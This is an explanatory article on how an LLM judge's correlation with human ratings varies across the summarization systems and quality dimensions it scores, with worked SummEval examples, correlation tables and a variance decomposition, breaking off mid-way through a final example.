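# Why an LLM judge's agreement with human ratings varies across the systems and quality dimensions it scores

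## What it means for a judge to agree with human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text written by another system. Developers use judges to compare summarizers, chatbots and search engines, and to sort good outputs from bad ones, because human raters are slow and expensive. To test whether a judge can replace human raters, they usually run it on texts that people have already rated and correlate the two sets of scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, notes that this is still the common practice, and that people often treat the resulting correlation as a property of the judge itself.

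A judge's overall correlation with human ratings can differ widely from its correlation on any one system's outputs. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model) rate 1,200 news summaries, 100 from each of 12 summarization systems, for factual consistency, meaning whether a summary stays true to its article. The Spearman correlation between ChatGPT's scores and those of human experts was 0.423 over all the summaries, but within single systems it ranged from -0.086 (T5) to 0.528 (GPT-2). Someone who relied on the overall figure and used ChatGPT to pick out T5's most faithful summaries might as well have picked at random. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but the same calculation applies to any judge.

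### What a judge returns

Here, "judge" means a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Other automatic scorers are "metrics", such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A "candidate" is a system whose outputs are scored, and a "dimension" is one quality that raters score separately, such as fluency. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) also calls the evaluated models candidates, but *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) uses the word for each individual output.

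*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) breaks a typical judge prompt into four parts: a description of the rating task, a definition of the dimension with its criteria, the text to be rated, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating and largely determines its format.

In the scoring format, the judge gives a number to a single output. Shen and colleagues tried two versions. One asked ChatGPT for a one-sentence reason and then a score from one to five, and this version produced the 0.423. The other was a multiple-choice question in which each of five options paired a description with a fixed score. Researchers also extract the number in different ways. Chiang and Lee sample 20 answers and average the scores. Narayanan doesn't have the model generate any text, and takes the mean of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the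 model assigns to each.

In the pairwise format, the judge sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one or declares a tie. Shen and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, in case the judge favoured whichever summary came first. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and comparing all of them on 100 articles in both orders would have taken 13,200 calls to the model, against 1,200 for scoring, so the team compared only 11 pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems. It adds that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

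A yes/no judge answers one question about one output. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) includes an example prompt for checking whether an article supports a given sentence.

The scoring format limits how finely a judge can separate outputs. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, scored 15,406 responses under five formats with three judges. With a yes/no verdict, the top score was tied in 77–78% of prompts, so a program choosing the best response usually had to pick at random among the tied ones. A 0–100 scale did better, but was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct values, and pairs of responses tied 67% of the time. Asking the judge to compare the two responses directly recovered distinctions that the scores had hidden.

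### Three correlation coefficients

The judge's score is compared with a human reference score, normally the average of several people's ratings of the same output on the same dimension. Suppose five outputs have the scores below, with people using a scale of 1 to 5 and the judge a scale of 1 to 10.

| Output | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
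| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| e | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All three coefficients in common use run from -1 (perfectly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson's $r$ measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

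Here $x_i$ is the judge's score for output $i$, $z_i$ is the human score, and the bars denote means. The human mean is 3, so the human deviations are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. The judge's mean is 4, so its deviations are -2, -3, -1, 0 and 6. The products of the paired deviations sum to 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 12 = 19. The squared deviations sum to 10 for the human scores and 50 for the judge's, so $r = 19/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.85$.

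Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of output $i$ and $n$ is the number of outputs. The ranks differ by one for a and for b, and agree elsewhere, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. This is higher than Pearson's $r$ because the judge's outsized 10 for output e no longer matters. If the judge had given e a 5, Pearson's $r$ would have been 0.90 too.

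Kendall's $\tau$ compares how people and the judge order each pair of outputs. Five outputs make ten pairs. Here, people and the judge order nine pairs the same way (concordant pairs) and one pair, a and b, differently (a discordant pair), so $\tau = (9 - 1)/10 = 0.80$.

Ties complicate this, and judges produce many of them. The usual variant is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_z)}}$$

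where $C$ and $D$ count the concordant and discordant pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_z$ count the pairs that only the judge or only the people left tied. If the judge had given d a 3, level with c, then $C = 8$, $D = 1$ and $T_x = 1$, and $\tau_b = 7/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.74$. The simpler $\tau_a$ divides by all ten pairs and gives 0.70. The choice can matter a great deal: Gondara and colleagues found that $\tau_b$ ranked the yes/no format best of those they tested while $\tau_a$ ranked it last, because $\tau_b$ discounts exactly the ties that a selection program has to break at random.

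A constant error doesn't change any of the coefficients. Adding 2 to every judge score in the table also raises the judge's mean by 2, so the deviations from the mean, the ranks and the order of every pair stay the same, and the three results are still 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. In the study by Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT's reason-then-score ratings for fluency averaged 2.59 while the experts' averaged 4.61, and no correlation could have revealed that gap. A correlation therefore can't validate a rule such as "keep every summary that scores at least 4", because the rule depends on the absolute level of the scores.

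### The same scores at three levels

Measuring agreement requires choosing a coefficient and the outputs to compute it over. Suppose two systems, P and Q, have each produced one output for the same four inputs.

| Input | P, human | P, judge | Q, human | Q, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

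The pooled correlation ignores who wrote what and uses all eight outputs together. With Pearson's $r$ it is 10/12, or 0.83.

The per-candidate correlation is computed separately for each system, using only that system's outputs. For Q it is 1, because the judge reproduces the human scores exactly. For P it is 0, because the judge's scores vary but have no linear relation to the human scores.

The system-level correlation is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' average scores for each system. Here it is 1, but that means very little with only two systems. Two points always lie on a line, so the correlation can only be 1 or -1, or undefined if the judge or the humans give both systems the same average.

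In symbols, let $x_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ be the judge's and the human score for system $i$ on input $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, and let $c$ be any of the three coefficients. Then

$$C_{\text{pooled}} = c\big((x_{ij})_{\text{all } i,j},\ (z_{ij})_{\text{all } i,j}\big)$$

$$C_i = c\big((x_{ij})_{j=1}^{M},\ (z_{ij})_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

$$C_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_i)_{i=1}^{N},\ (\bar{z}_i)_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

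where $C_i$ is the per-candidate correlation for system $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{z}_i$ are that system's average scores. A constant error that affects only one system behaves differently from one that affects all of them. Take 2 off every judge score for P, and the per-candidate correlations stay at 0 and 1 while the pooled correlation drops from 0.83 to 0.29.

The levels also give clearly different correlations on real data. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for GPT-4o as a judge with several scales and sampling settings, averaged over 30 sets of human ratings. Its system-level correlation was about 0.92, its pooled correlation was between 0.50 and 0.58, and its average per-candidate correlation was between 0.32 and 0.39. An accurate report of the same scores can therefore give GPT-4o's correlation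 with humans as 0.92 or 0.35, depending on the level.

The level of a published correlation isn't always obvious. Gao and colleagues call the pooled correlation "global" and the average of the per-candidate correlations "item-level", while Chiang and Lee call the pooled one "dataset-level". A fourth grouping correlates across systems within each input and then averages over inputs. In the small table it comes to 1, because the judge puts P above Q on every input. Chiang and Lee report pooled Pearson correlations and Kendall correlations of this fourth kind in the same table, so the two columns differ in grouping as well as in coefficient.

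### SummEval

Most of the evidence on judges and summaries comes from one dataset, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for each of 100 news articles drawn at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a standard summarization corpus. Four of the systems are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the article. Shen and colleagues used the other 12, which are abstractive and write their own wording.

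Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Coherence is how well the sentences together form an organized account of the topic. Consistency is factual alignment with the article, with a penalty for invented facts. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences in grammar, formatting and readability. Relevance is the selection of important content, with a penalty for redundancy and excess information.

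Two examples from the dataset show how far a summary's fluency and consistency ratings can diverge. Both summarize a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. In one, the whole incident is "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts rated it 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency. The other gets the facts right but repeats "camera camera camera", and they rated it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

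Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary. The experts had all written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis. Studies of LLM judges normally use the average of the three expert scores as the human reference, and the crowdworkers' average scores hardly correlate with it.

The experts scored in two rounds. In the second, they reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, with the others' scores visible. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise reflects corrected mistakes, but some may come from experts moving towards each other's scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The three experts' final scores are therefore not independent.

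Averaging three ratings on a five-point scale allows only 13 different values, and most summaries receive one of the top few for consistency and fluency. Gao and colleagues report that the share of ties among the human scores is 0.67 for consistency and 0.53 for fluency, compared with 0.10 for coherence and 0.13 for relevance.

Anyone rerunning these analyses should check which copy of the data they have. Narayanan found one public release that keeps only a single averaged score per summary, so it can't be used to study individual raters, and another with 17 systems instead of 16. The article identifier repeats across systems, so code that uses it alone as a key reduces 1,600 summaries to 100 without raising an error.

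### What people use the correlation to decide

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) tested metrics separately on ranking all systems, ranking the best ones, comparing two systems and scoring single summaries, and found that a metric good at one task could be poor at another. The same is true of LLM judges, which are most often used for three kinds of decision.

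When a judge is used to rank a set of systems, the natural check is the system-level correlation with human ratings, which has only one data point per system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges rank nine systems and compared each ranking with the human one. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two more and 0.167 for the last. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so those values correspond to 2, 6 and 15 pairs ordered differently from the human ranking. A high value can also come mostly from pairs that are easy to order. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on judges in information retrieval, leaves open whether they can separate strong systems whose differences are small but meaningful.

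A judge can also be used to score a new system and see where it falls among existing ones. Nobody has rated the new system's outputs, so all the evidence for the judge comes from other systems. The systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019, so relying on a SummEval correlation for a current model assumes that the judge's scores relate to human ratings in much the same way for that model as for the older systems. The per-candidate correlations are one way to check how consistent that relationship was even among the older systems.

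The last use is filtering single outputs, for example to choose training data or to hold back bad answers from users. If the outputs all come from one system, the per-candidate correlation for that system is the relevant figure. A developer running system P from the table above could cite a pooled correlation of 0.83 for the judge and still have a filter that can't separate P's good outputs from its bad ones.

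## Measuring agreement one system at a time

Shen and colleagues computed a per-candidate correlation for each of the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval and checked whether it was lower for better systems. The method needs only the data used in a pooled validation and a record of which system wrote each output.

### The procedure

As before, $z_{ij}$ is the average human score for output $j$ of system $i$. There are $k$ systems with $n$ outputs each (here $k = 12$ and $n = 100$). For each dimension:

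1. Group the outputs by the system that wrote them.
2. For each system, correlate the judge's scores with the human scores. This is the per-candidate correlation, written $C_i$ earlier and $P_i$ from here on.

3. Report the spread of the $P_i$, for example as a range or an interquartile range.
4. Average each system's human scores to get a measure of its quality:

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}$$

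5. Correlate quality with agreement across the systems. The result is the meta-correlation:

$$M = \rho\big((Q_i)_{i=1}^{k},\ (P_i)_{i=1}^{k}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ can be Spearman's, Pearson's or Kendall's coefficient, but it should be the same one in steps 2 and 5. If agreement is unrelated to quality, $M$ should be close to zero. A negative $M$ means the judge agrees less with people on better systems.

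A judge with an $M$ close to zero may still be unstable, because its $P_i$ can differ widely for reasons unrelated to quality, which is why step 3 matters. Shen and colleagues suggest that a judge with uneven correlations may unfairly favour some systems. Detecting favouritism takes a separate test, though, because a constant error in one system's scores leaves its $P_i$ unchanged.

### The two scoring prompts

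The reason-then-score prompt for relevance asks the model to score a summary from one ("irrelevance") to five ("perfect relevance"). It then defines relevance, gives the article and the summary, and ends with "Provide your reason in one sentence, then give a final score".

The multiple-choice prompt has the same definition, but the model answers with a letter from A to E. A means the summary is totally irrelevant to the article and gets a score of one. B means most of it is irrelevant, C that some is relevant and some isn't, D that most is relevant, and E that all of it is, which gets a score of five. Shen and colleagues added this version because the reasons a model writes don't always make sense, and a bad reason could lead to a bad score.

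The definitions combine the first sentence of SummEval's own definition with phrases a language model produced when asked to define the word. The models scored each summary in a new conversation at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word. ChatGPT scored all 1,200 summaries with both prompts, and GPT-4 scored them with only the reason-then-score prompt.

Both judges are March 2023 snapshots that are now obsolete, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the ChatGPT snapshot by the time the paper came out. Their figures are not a sound basis for deciding whether to trust a current model.

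### A worked example: ChatGPT on consistency

The table below gives each system's average human score for consistency and ChatGPT's Spearman correlation with the experts on that system's 100 summaries. ChatGPT used the reason-then-score prompt. Rank 1 is the lowest value in each column.

| System | $Q_i$ | $P_i$ | Rank of $Q_i$ | Rank of $P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve-abs | 3.27 | 0.404 | 1 | 11 |
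| GPT-2 | 3.40 | 0.528 | 2 | 12 |
| Bottom-Up | 4.25 | 0.305 | 3 | 10 |
| Pointer Generator | 4.65 | 0.229 | 4 | 9 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 4.67 | 0.119 | 5 | 6 |
| ROUGESal | 4.82 | 0.178 | 6 | 7 |
| Multi-task | 4.90 | 0.114 | 7 | 5 |
| Pegasus | 4.91 | 0.003 | 8 | 3 |
| T5 | 4.93 | -0.086 | 9 | 1 |
| BART | 4.94 | -0.072 | 10 | 2 |
| Closed book decoder | 4.95 | 0.189 | 11 | 8 |
| Unified-ext-abs | 4.96 | 0.087 | 12 | 4 |

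The mean of the 12 correlations is 0.17 and the median is 0.15. Their range is 0.61, their standard deviation is 0.18, and the middle half lies between about 0.05 and 0.27. The pooled correlation for the same scores is 0.423, and only GPT-2's per-candidate correlation is higher. The pooled figure exceeds the others because it also reflects how well the judge distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

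ChatGPT's correlation with human ratings of consistency is lowest for BART, Pegasus, T5 and Unified-ext-abs, the four systems with the highest human scores averaged over all four dimensions. The correlation for each is between -0.09 and 0.09, so ChatGPT was almost no help in finding unfaithful summaries from any of them.

To get $M$, take the difference between the two ranks in each row, square it and add up the squares. The sum is 506, so with Spearman's formula

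$$M = 1 - \frac{6 \times 506}{12 \times 143} \approx -0.77$$

The paper reports -0.811. $M$ takes that value if BART and Closed book decoder, whose human averages differ by 0.01, swap places in the quality ranking, which makes the sum 518. The same swap also reproduces the published Kendall version, -0.636. Rounding the averages for print could not produce this swap, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers that still differ afterwards, and no two systems in the table are tied. The original calculation therefore probably used human averages slightly different from the printed ones. The discrepancy is harmless here, but it shows how sensitive a rank correlation over 12 systems is when several of them have nearly equal averages.

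Agreement falls steeply as quality rises among the five systems with averages below 4.7 ($M = -0.90$), but among the seven above 4.7, $M$ is only -0.11, or -0.29 with the two systems swapped. So the result doesn't imply that ChatGPT would agree with people less on a system slightly better than BART than on BART itself.

### The other dimensions, and GPT-4

The same calculation for all four dimensions gives the following Spearman correlations, with the reason-then-score prompt throughout.

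| Judge and dimension | Pooled | Mean $P_i$ | Median $P_i$ | Lowest $P_i$ | Highest $P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, coherence | 0.388 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.174 | 0.455 |
| ChatGPT, consistency | 0.423 | 0.17 | 0.15 | -0.086 | 0.528 |
| ChatGPT, fluency | 0.285 | 0.12 | 0.09 | -0.114 | 0.367 |
| ChatGPT, relevance | 0.448 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.201 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4, coherence | 0.427 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.584 |
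| GPT-4, consistency | 0.556 | 0.36 | 0.38 | -0.040 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4, fluency | 0.498 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.091 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4, relevance | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.510 |

In every row, the mean per-candidate correlation is lower than the pooled one. ChatGPT's medians range from 0.09 for fluency to 0.38 for coherence, which is what Shen and colleagues mean when they call ChatGPT dimension-dependent. GPT-4's medians vary less, falling between 0.29 and 0.38.

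Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4, the stronger judge, didn't make agreement more even across systems. GPT-4's mean per-candidate correlation was more than double ChatGPT's for consistency and fluency, but no higher for coherence and slightly lower for relevance. The range of per-candidate correlations for coherence doubled, from 0.28 to 0.56. On BART's summaries, GPT-4's coherence scores correlated at just 0.026 with the experts'. The pooled correlation for coherence, which rose slightly from 0.388 to 0.427, doesn't show this unevenness.

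GPT-4's consistency row covers 11 systems, because GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from Unified-ext-abs a score of 5, which leaves $P_i$ undefined. The experts' average for those summaries was 4.96, so GPT-4's scores were very close to theirs on average, and the undefined value isn't necessarily a sign of bad judging. But identical scores can't be used to identify the few summaries that the experts marked down. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law that compared a judge with blind human reviewers, the judge also gave all 15 solutions written by language models the same score on some dimensions. Anyone who runs this analysis should list the undefined cases, because otherwise readers won't know that the systems on which the judge made no distinctions are missing.

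The $P_i$ also depend on the prompt and on the correlation coefficient. With the multiple-choice prompt, ChatGPT's mean correlation for consistency was almost the same as before (0.16), but its correlation on ROUGESal rose from 0.178 to 0.471. For fluency, the range widened to 0.77, with correlations between -0.275 on Pegasus and 0.494 on GPT-2. With the reason-then-score prompt, the consistency correlation on Pegasus was 0.003 using Spearman's coefficient and 0.305 using Pearson's. When nearly every human score is close to 5, a few badly rated summaries that the judge also scores low can produce most of a Pearson correlation but have little effect on Spearman's, which uses only ranks.

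### Does agreement fall as systems improve?

Shen and colleagues computed $M$ for ChatGPT with three further prompts. Two are versions of the original prompts with SummEval's full definitions, and the third, from earlier work, asks for one to five stars. They also tested three sizes of the 2023 open-weight model Llama 2 and several metrics. One of these metrics, BARTScore, uses the language model BART to calculate how probable a summary is given its article, and BARTScore-CNN is a version tuned on CNN/DailyMail. All values below use Spearman's coefficient.

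| Scorer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.000 | -0.490 | -0.420 | -0.420 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.559 | -0.259 | -0.217 | -0.084 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.231 | -0.510 | -0.168 | -0.224 |
| BARTScore | -0.916 | -0.266 | 0.154 | -0.769 |
| BARTScore-CNN | -0.748 | -0.671 | -0.510 | -0.825 |
| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | -0.042 | -0.811 | -0.748 | -0.559 |
| ChatGPT, multiple choice | -0.175 | -0.818 | -0.622 | -0.350 |
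| ChatGPT, reason-then-score, full definitions | -0.559 | -0.748 | -0.825 | -0.385 |
| ChatGPT, multiple choice, full definitions | -0.308 | -0.545 | -0.811 | -0.217 |
| ChatGPT, stars | -0.084 | -0.664 | -0.441 | -0.497 |
| GPT-4, reason-then-score | -0.531 | -0.600 | -0.839 | -0.958 |
| Llama 2 7B, reason-then-score | 0.245 | -0.524 | -0.042 | 0.238 |
| Llama 2 13B, reason-then-score | -0.287 | -0.580 | -0.455 | -0.049 |
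| Llama 2 70B, reason-then-score | -0.420 | -0.811 | -0.322 | -0.238 |

With 12 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Many of the individual values fall short. But 34 of the 36 values for language models are negative, including all nine for consistency, which range from -0.524 to -0.818. These results aren't independent, though, because every row uses the same summaries and human ratings.

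GPT-4's -0.958 for relevance is the most extreme value in the table. Its correlations with the experts were between 0.41 and 0.51 on the five systems with the lowest human scores for relevance, and between 0.005 and 0.21 on the four with the highest. Shen and colleagues speculate that training GPT-4 to avoid false statements made it a better judge of consistency but a worse one of relevance, though they didn't test this.

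BARTScore, which isn't an LLM judge, shows the same pattern, with an $M$ of -0.916 for coherence. None of the ROUGE variants has a significantly negative $M$, and Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to biases in neural models. A simpler possible explanation is that ROUGE agrees poorly with the experts to begin with, with pooled correlations between 0.05 and 0.32, so it has little agreement to lose on better systems. Similarly, Llama 2 7B had a pooled correlation of -0.001 for coherence, so its $M$ of 0.245 is no evidence of stability. $M$ is only informative for a scorer that agrees with people reasonably well on at least some systems.

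The choice of correlation coefficient can also change the conclusion. For GPT-4 on consistency, $M$ is -0.600 with Spearman's coefficient, -0.236 with Kendall's and -0.103 with Pearson's. For relevance, the three values are -0.958, -0.848 and -0.880, so $M$ is strongly negative whichever coefficient is used.

Shen and colleagues found that language models' scores correlate less with human ratings on better systems. They conclude that the models become less reliable judges as summarizers improve, and warn that such judges could therefore mislead people more. But the lower correlations don't clearly show worse judging, because the ratings of a good system bunch near the top of the scale, and that lowers a correlation by itself.

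The paper acknowledges that, with only 12 systems, $M$ may depend on which ones were in the dataset. Each $P_i$ rests on 100 summaries and has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so some of the spread is noise. The paper also suggests that the per-system correlations might improve with more summaries. More summaries would make them more precise, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be higher.

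### Per-system results since 2023

Nobody appears to have published this analysis again for summarization with a judge from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies still use SummEval, but they report agreement only for all the systems together.

Narayanan, for example, tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The pooled Pearson correlation with the experts, averaged over the four dimensions, rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest. The largest model's correlation was 0.43 on fluency and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three dimensions. These figures include the extractive systems, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, and they don't show whether larger judges are better at ranking summaries from any single system.

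Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as judges, each with about 27 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike a correlation, also falls when the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but negative for fluency (-0.42 for Gemma and -0.11 for Qwen). The test set had 320 summaries from 16 systems, or about 20 per system, which is too few to calculate a useful correlation for each system.

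Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) come closest to a breakdown by system in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They had 17 open-weight models rate all the SummEval summaries. They then fitted a statistical model separately to the human ratings and the judges' ratings, predicting each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the dimension. They counted a summary as "hard" on a dimension for a group of raters if the gap between the group's actual and predicted ratings was larger than that group's median gap, so about half of all cases were hard for each group.

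For extractive systems, 51.8% of cases were hard for the judges and 38.9% for people. For abstractive systems, the figures were 49.4% and 53.7%. So the type of system makes some difference to how erratic the judges are compared with people, but much less than the quality dimension does. These percentages measure how well each group's ratings fit a model, so they can't replace a correlation between the judges' ratings and people's.

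The gap matters because current summarizers score at the high end of the scale, where the 2023 judges did worst. *References Matter* (2025) had three master's students in computational linguistics rate summaries that Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-7B and a small Llama 3 model wrote of 48 documents, on the same four dimensions as SummEval. Every model averaged above 4 out of 5 on every dimension, and between 4.68 and 4.82 for fluency. The study found weak or no correlation between these ratings and metrics that compare a summary with a human-written reference. It didn't test any LLM judges. Someone could do so with its ratings, but an $M$ computed from only four systems would mean very little.

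Slightly more evidence is available outside summarization. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) uses 300 answers from a single small GPT-2 model, so its overall correlation between judge and human ratings is also the correlation for one system. That correlation was 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Noisy human ratings can't be the main reason for such low figures, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Even with 300 answers, the 95% interval for Qwen's correlation runs from 0.18 to 0.49. Both judges are small, however, and stronger ones might do much better on the same answers.

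*CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions that require local knowledge, compared Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts with human labels of whether answers were correct. The system-level correlation was above 0.95 in most conditions, but agreement on single answers was weaker. The judge tended to make mistakes on the same questions across systems. These errors lower agreement on every system, which is bad for filtering, but they don't obviously disadvantage any one system.

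### A judge with even agreement

The most recent per-system figures vary much less across systems, but they come from a very different task. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test of factual recall from 1,094 questions on which reputable sources disagree. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. The tested model has to give both dates from memory.

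GPT-5.6-Sol judged each answer using the question and the list of correct values. It gave full credit if the answer contained all of the values, partial credit if it contained only some, and no credit if it contained none or made a contradictory claim. Three graduate annotators applied the same three categories to answers from four leading models.

Because the verdicts are categories, the study reports Cohen's kappa instead of a correlation. Kappa is the share of matching verdicts, corrected for matches that would occur by chance:

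$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. For Kimi-K3, $p_o$ is 0.928 and $\kappa$ is 0.866, which implies that about 46% of the verdicts would have matched by chance.

| Tested model | Agreement (%) | $\kappa$ | Full credit, human (%) | Full credit, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 92.77 | 0.866 | 44.46 | 45.84 |
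| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 90.13 | 0.815 | 40.40 | 41.86 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.60 | 0.859 | 36.75 | 38.76 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 93.36 | 0.877 | 35.21 | 36.13 |

Kappa varies by only 0.06 across the four models, and the judge ranks them in the same order as the annotators. It scored every model slightly higher than the annotators did. The difference was largest, at 2.0 percentage points, for GPT-5.6-Sol, which is also the judge, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the others. With only four models, a difference this small doesn't establish that GPT-5.6-Sol favours its own answers.

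The newer judge is far stronger, but its task is also far easier, so this result doesn't prove that newer judges have solved the problem found in 2023. The prompt includes the correct answers, and the judge mainly has to check whether a short text contains them. A judge scoring coherence or relevance has no such list to check against. The four models were also fairly close in quality. Annotators gave each of them full credit on between 35% and 45% of the answers they checked, so each model produced a good mix of complete and incomplete answers for the judge to tell apart. BART's summaries averaged 4.94 out of 5 for consistency, which left almost no variation for ChatGPT to detect.

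## How a pooled correlation mixes two kinds of agreement

A judge can get a high pooled correlation by telling good systems from bad ones, by telling each system's good outputs from its bad ones, or both. A short calculation shows how much of the correlation comes from each.

### The decomposition

Take $k$ systems with $n$ outputs each, and let $x_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ again be the judge's and the human score for output $j$ of system $i$. The distance of any judge score from the overall mean has two parts:

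$$x_{ij} - \bar{x} = (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}) + (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)$$

The first bracket is how far the system's average lies from the overall average, and the second is how far the output lies from its own system's average. Human scores split in the same way. Multiplying the judge's distance by the human distance and averaging over all $kn$ outputs gives the covariance of the two sets of scores. The mixed products cancel, because deviations from a system's average always sum to zero within that system. This leaves

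$$\text{cov}(x,z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})(\bar{z}_i - \bar{z}) + \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i,j} (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)(z_{ij} - \bar{z}_i)$$

Pearson's $r$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Let $b_J$ be the share of the judge's score variance that lies between systems, meaning the variance of the system averages divided by the variance of all the scores, and let $b_H$ be the same share for the human scores. Then

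$$r = r_B\sqrt{b_J b_H} + r_W\sqrt{(1-b_J)(1-b_H)}$$

$r_B$ is the system-level correlation, and $r_W$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each system's average from its scores. The formula is exact for Pearson's coefficient and groups of equal size. It also works for Spearman's if each score is replaced by its rank among all outputs.

$r_W$ is like the mean of the per-candidate correlations, except that systems with more varied scores count for more. The experts' consistency scores for BART hardly vary, so they have little influence on $r_W$. $r_W$ can therefore be respectable even if the judge and the experts don't agree at all on BART.

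### A worked example from SummEval

Narayanan reports that Qwen2.5-32B's consistency scores have a pooled correlation of 0.605 with the experts' scores, with $b_J = 0.449$ and $b_H = 0.339$. These two values make the square roots 0.390 and 0.604.

The calculation also needs $r_B$, and the value used here, 0.95, is an assumption. It is in line with other judges. Gao and colleagues found an average of about 0.92 for GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's figure for consistency works out at 0.97 from the averages that Shen and colleagues published. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how well language models assess scientific connections, found 0.958 over 12 systems. With $r_B = 0.95$,

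$$r_W = \frac{0.605 - 0.95 \times 0.390}{0.604} \approx 0.39$$

About 0.37 of the pooled 0.605 comes from telling systems apart, and only 0.23 from telling apart summaries by the same system. This conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the value assumed for $r_B$. If $r_B$ were 0.8, $r_W$ would be 0.49, and if $r_B$ were 1, the highest possible value, $r_W$ would be 0.36.

The same judge's pooled correlation for relevance is almost identical, at 0.594. But only 17.9% of the variance in the experts' relevance ratings lies between systems, so telling systems apart contributes much less to the pooled correlation. With the same assumed $r_B$, $r_W$ is 0.49. The judge's pooled correlation is slightly higher for consistency, but it is probably better at judging relevance when filtering one system's summaries.

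### Two judges with opposite faults

Suppose three systems each answer the same four inputs, and two judges score the answers. Each cell lists the scores in input order.

| System | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 7, 7, 9, 9 |
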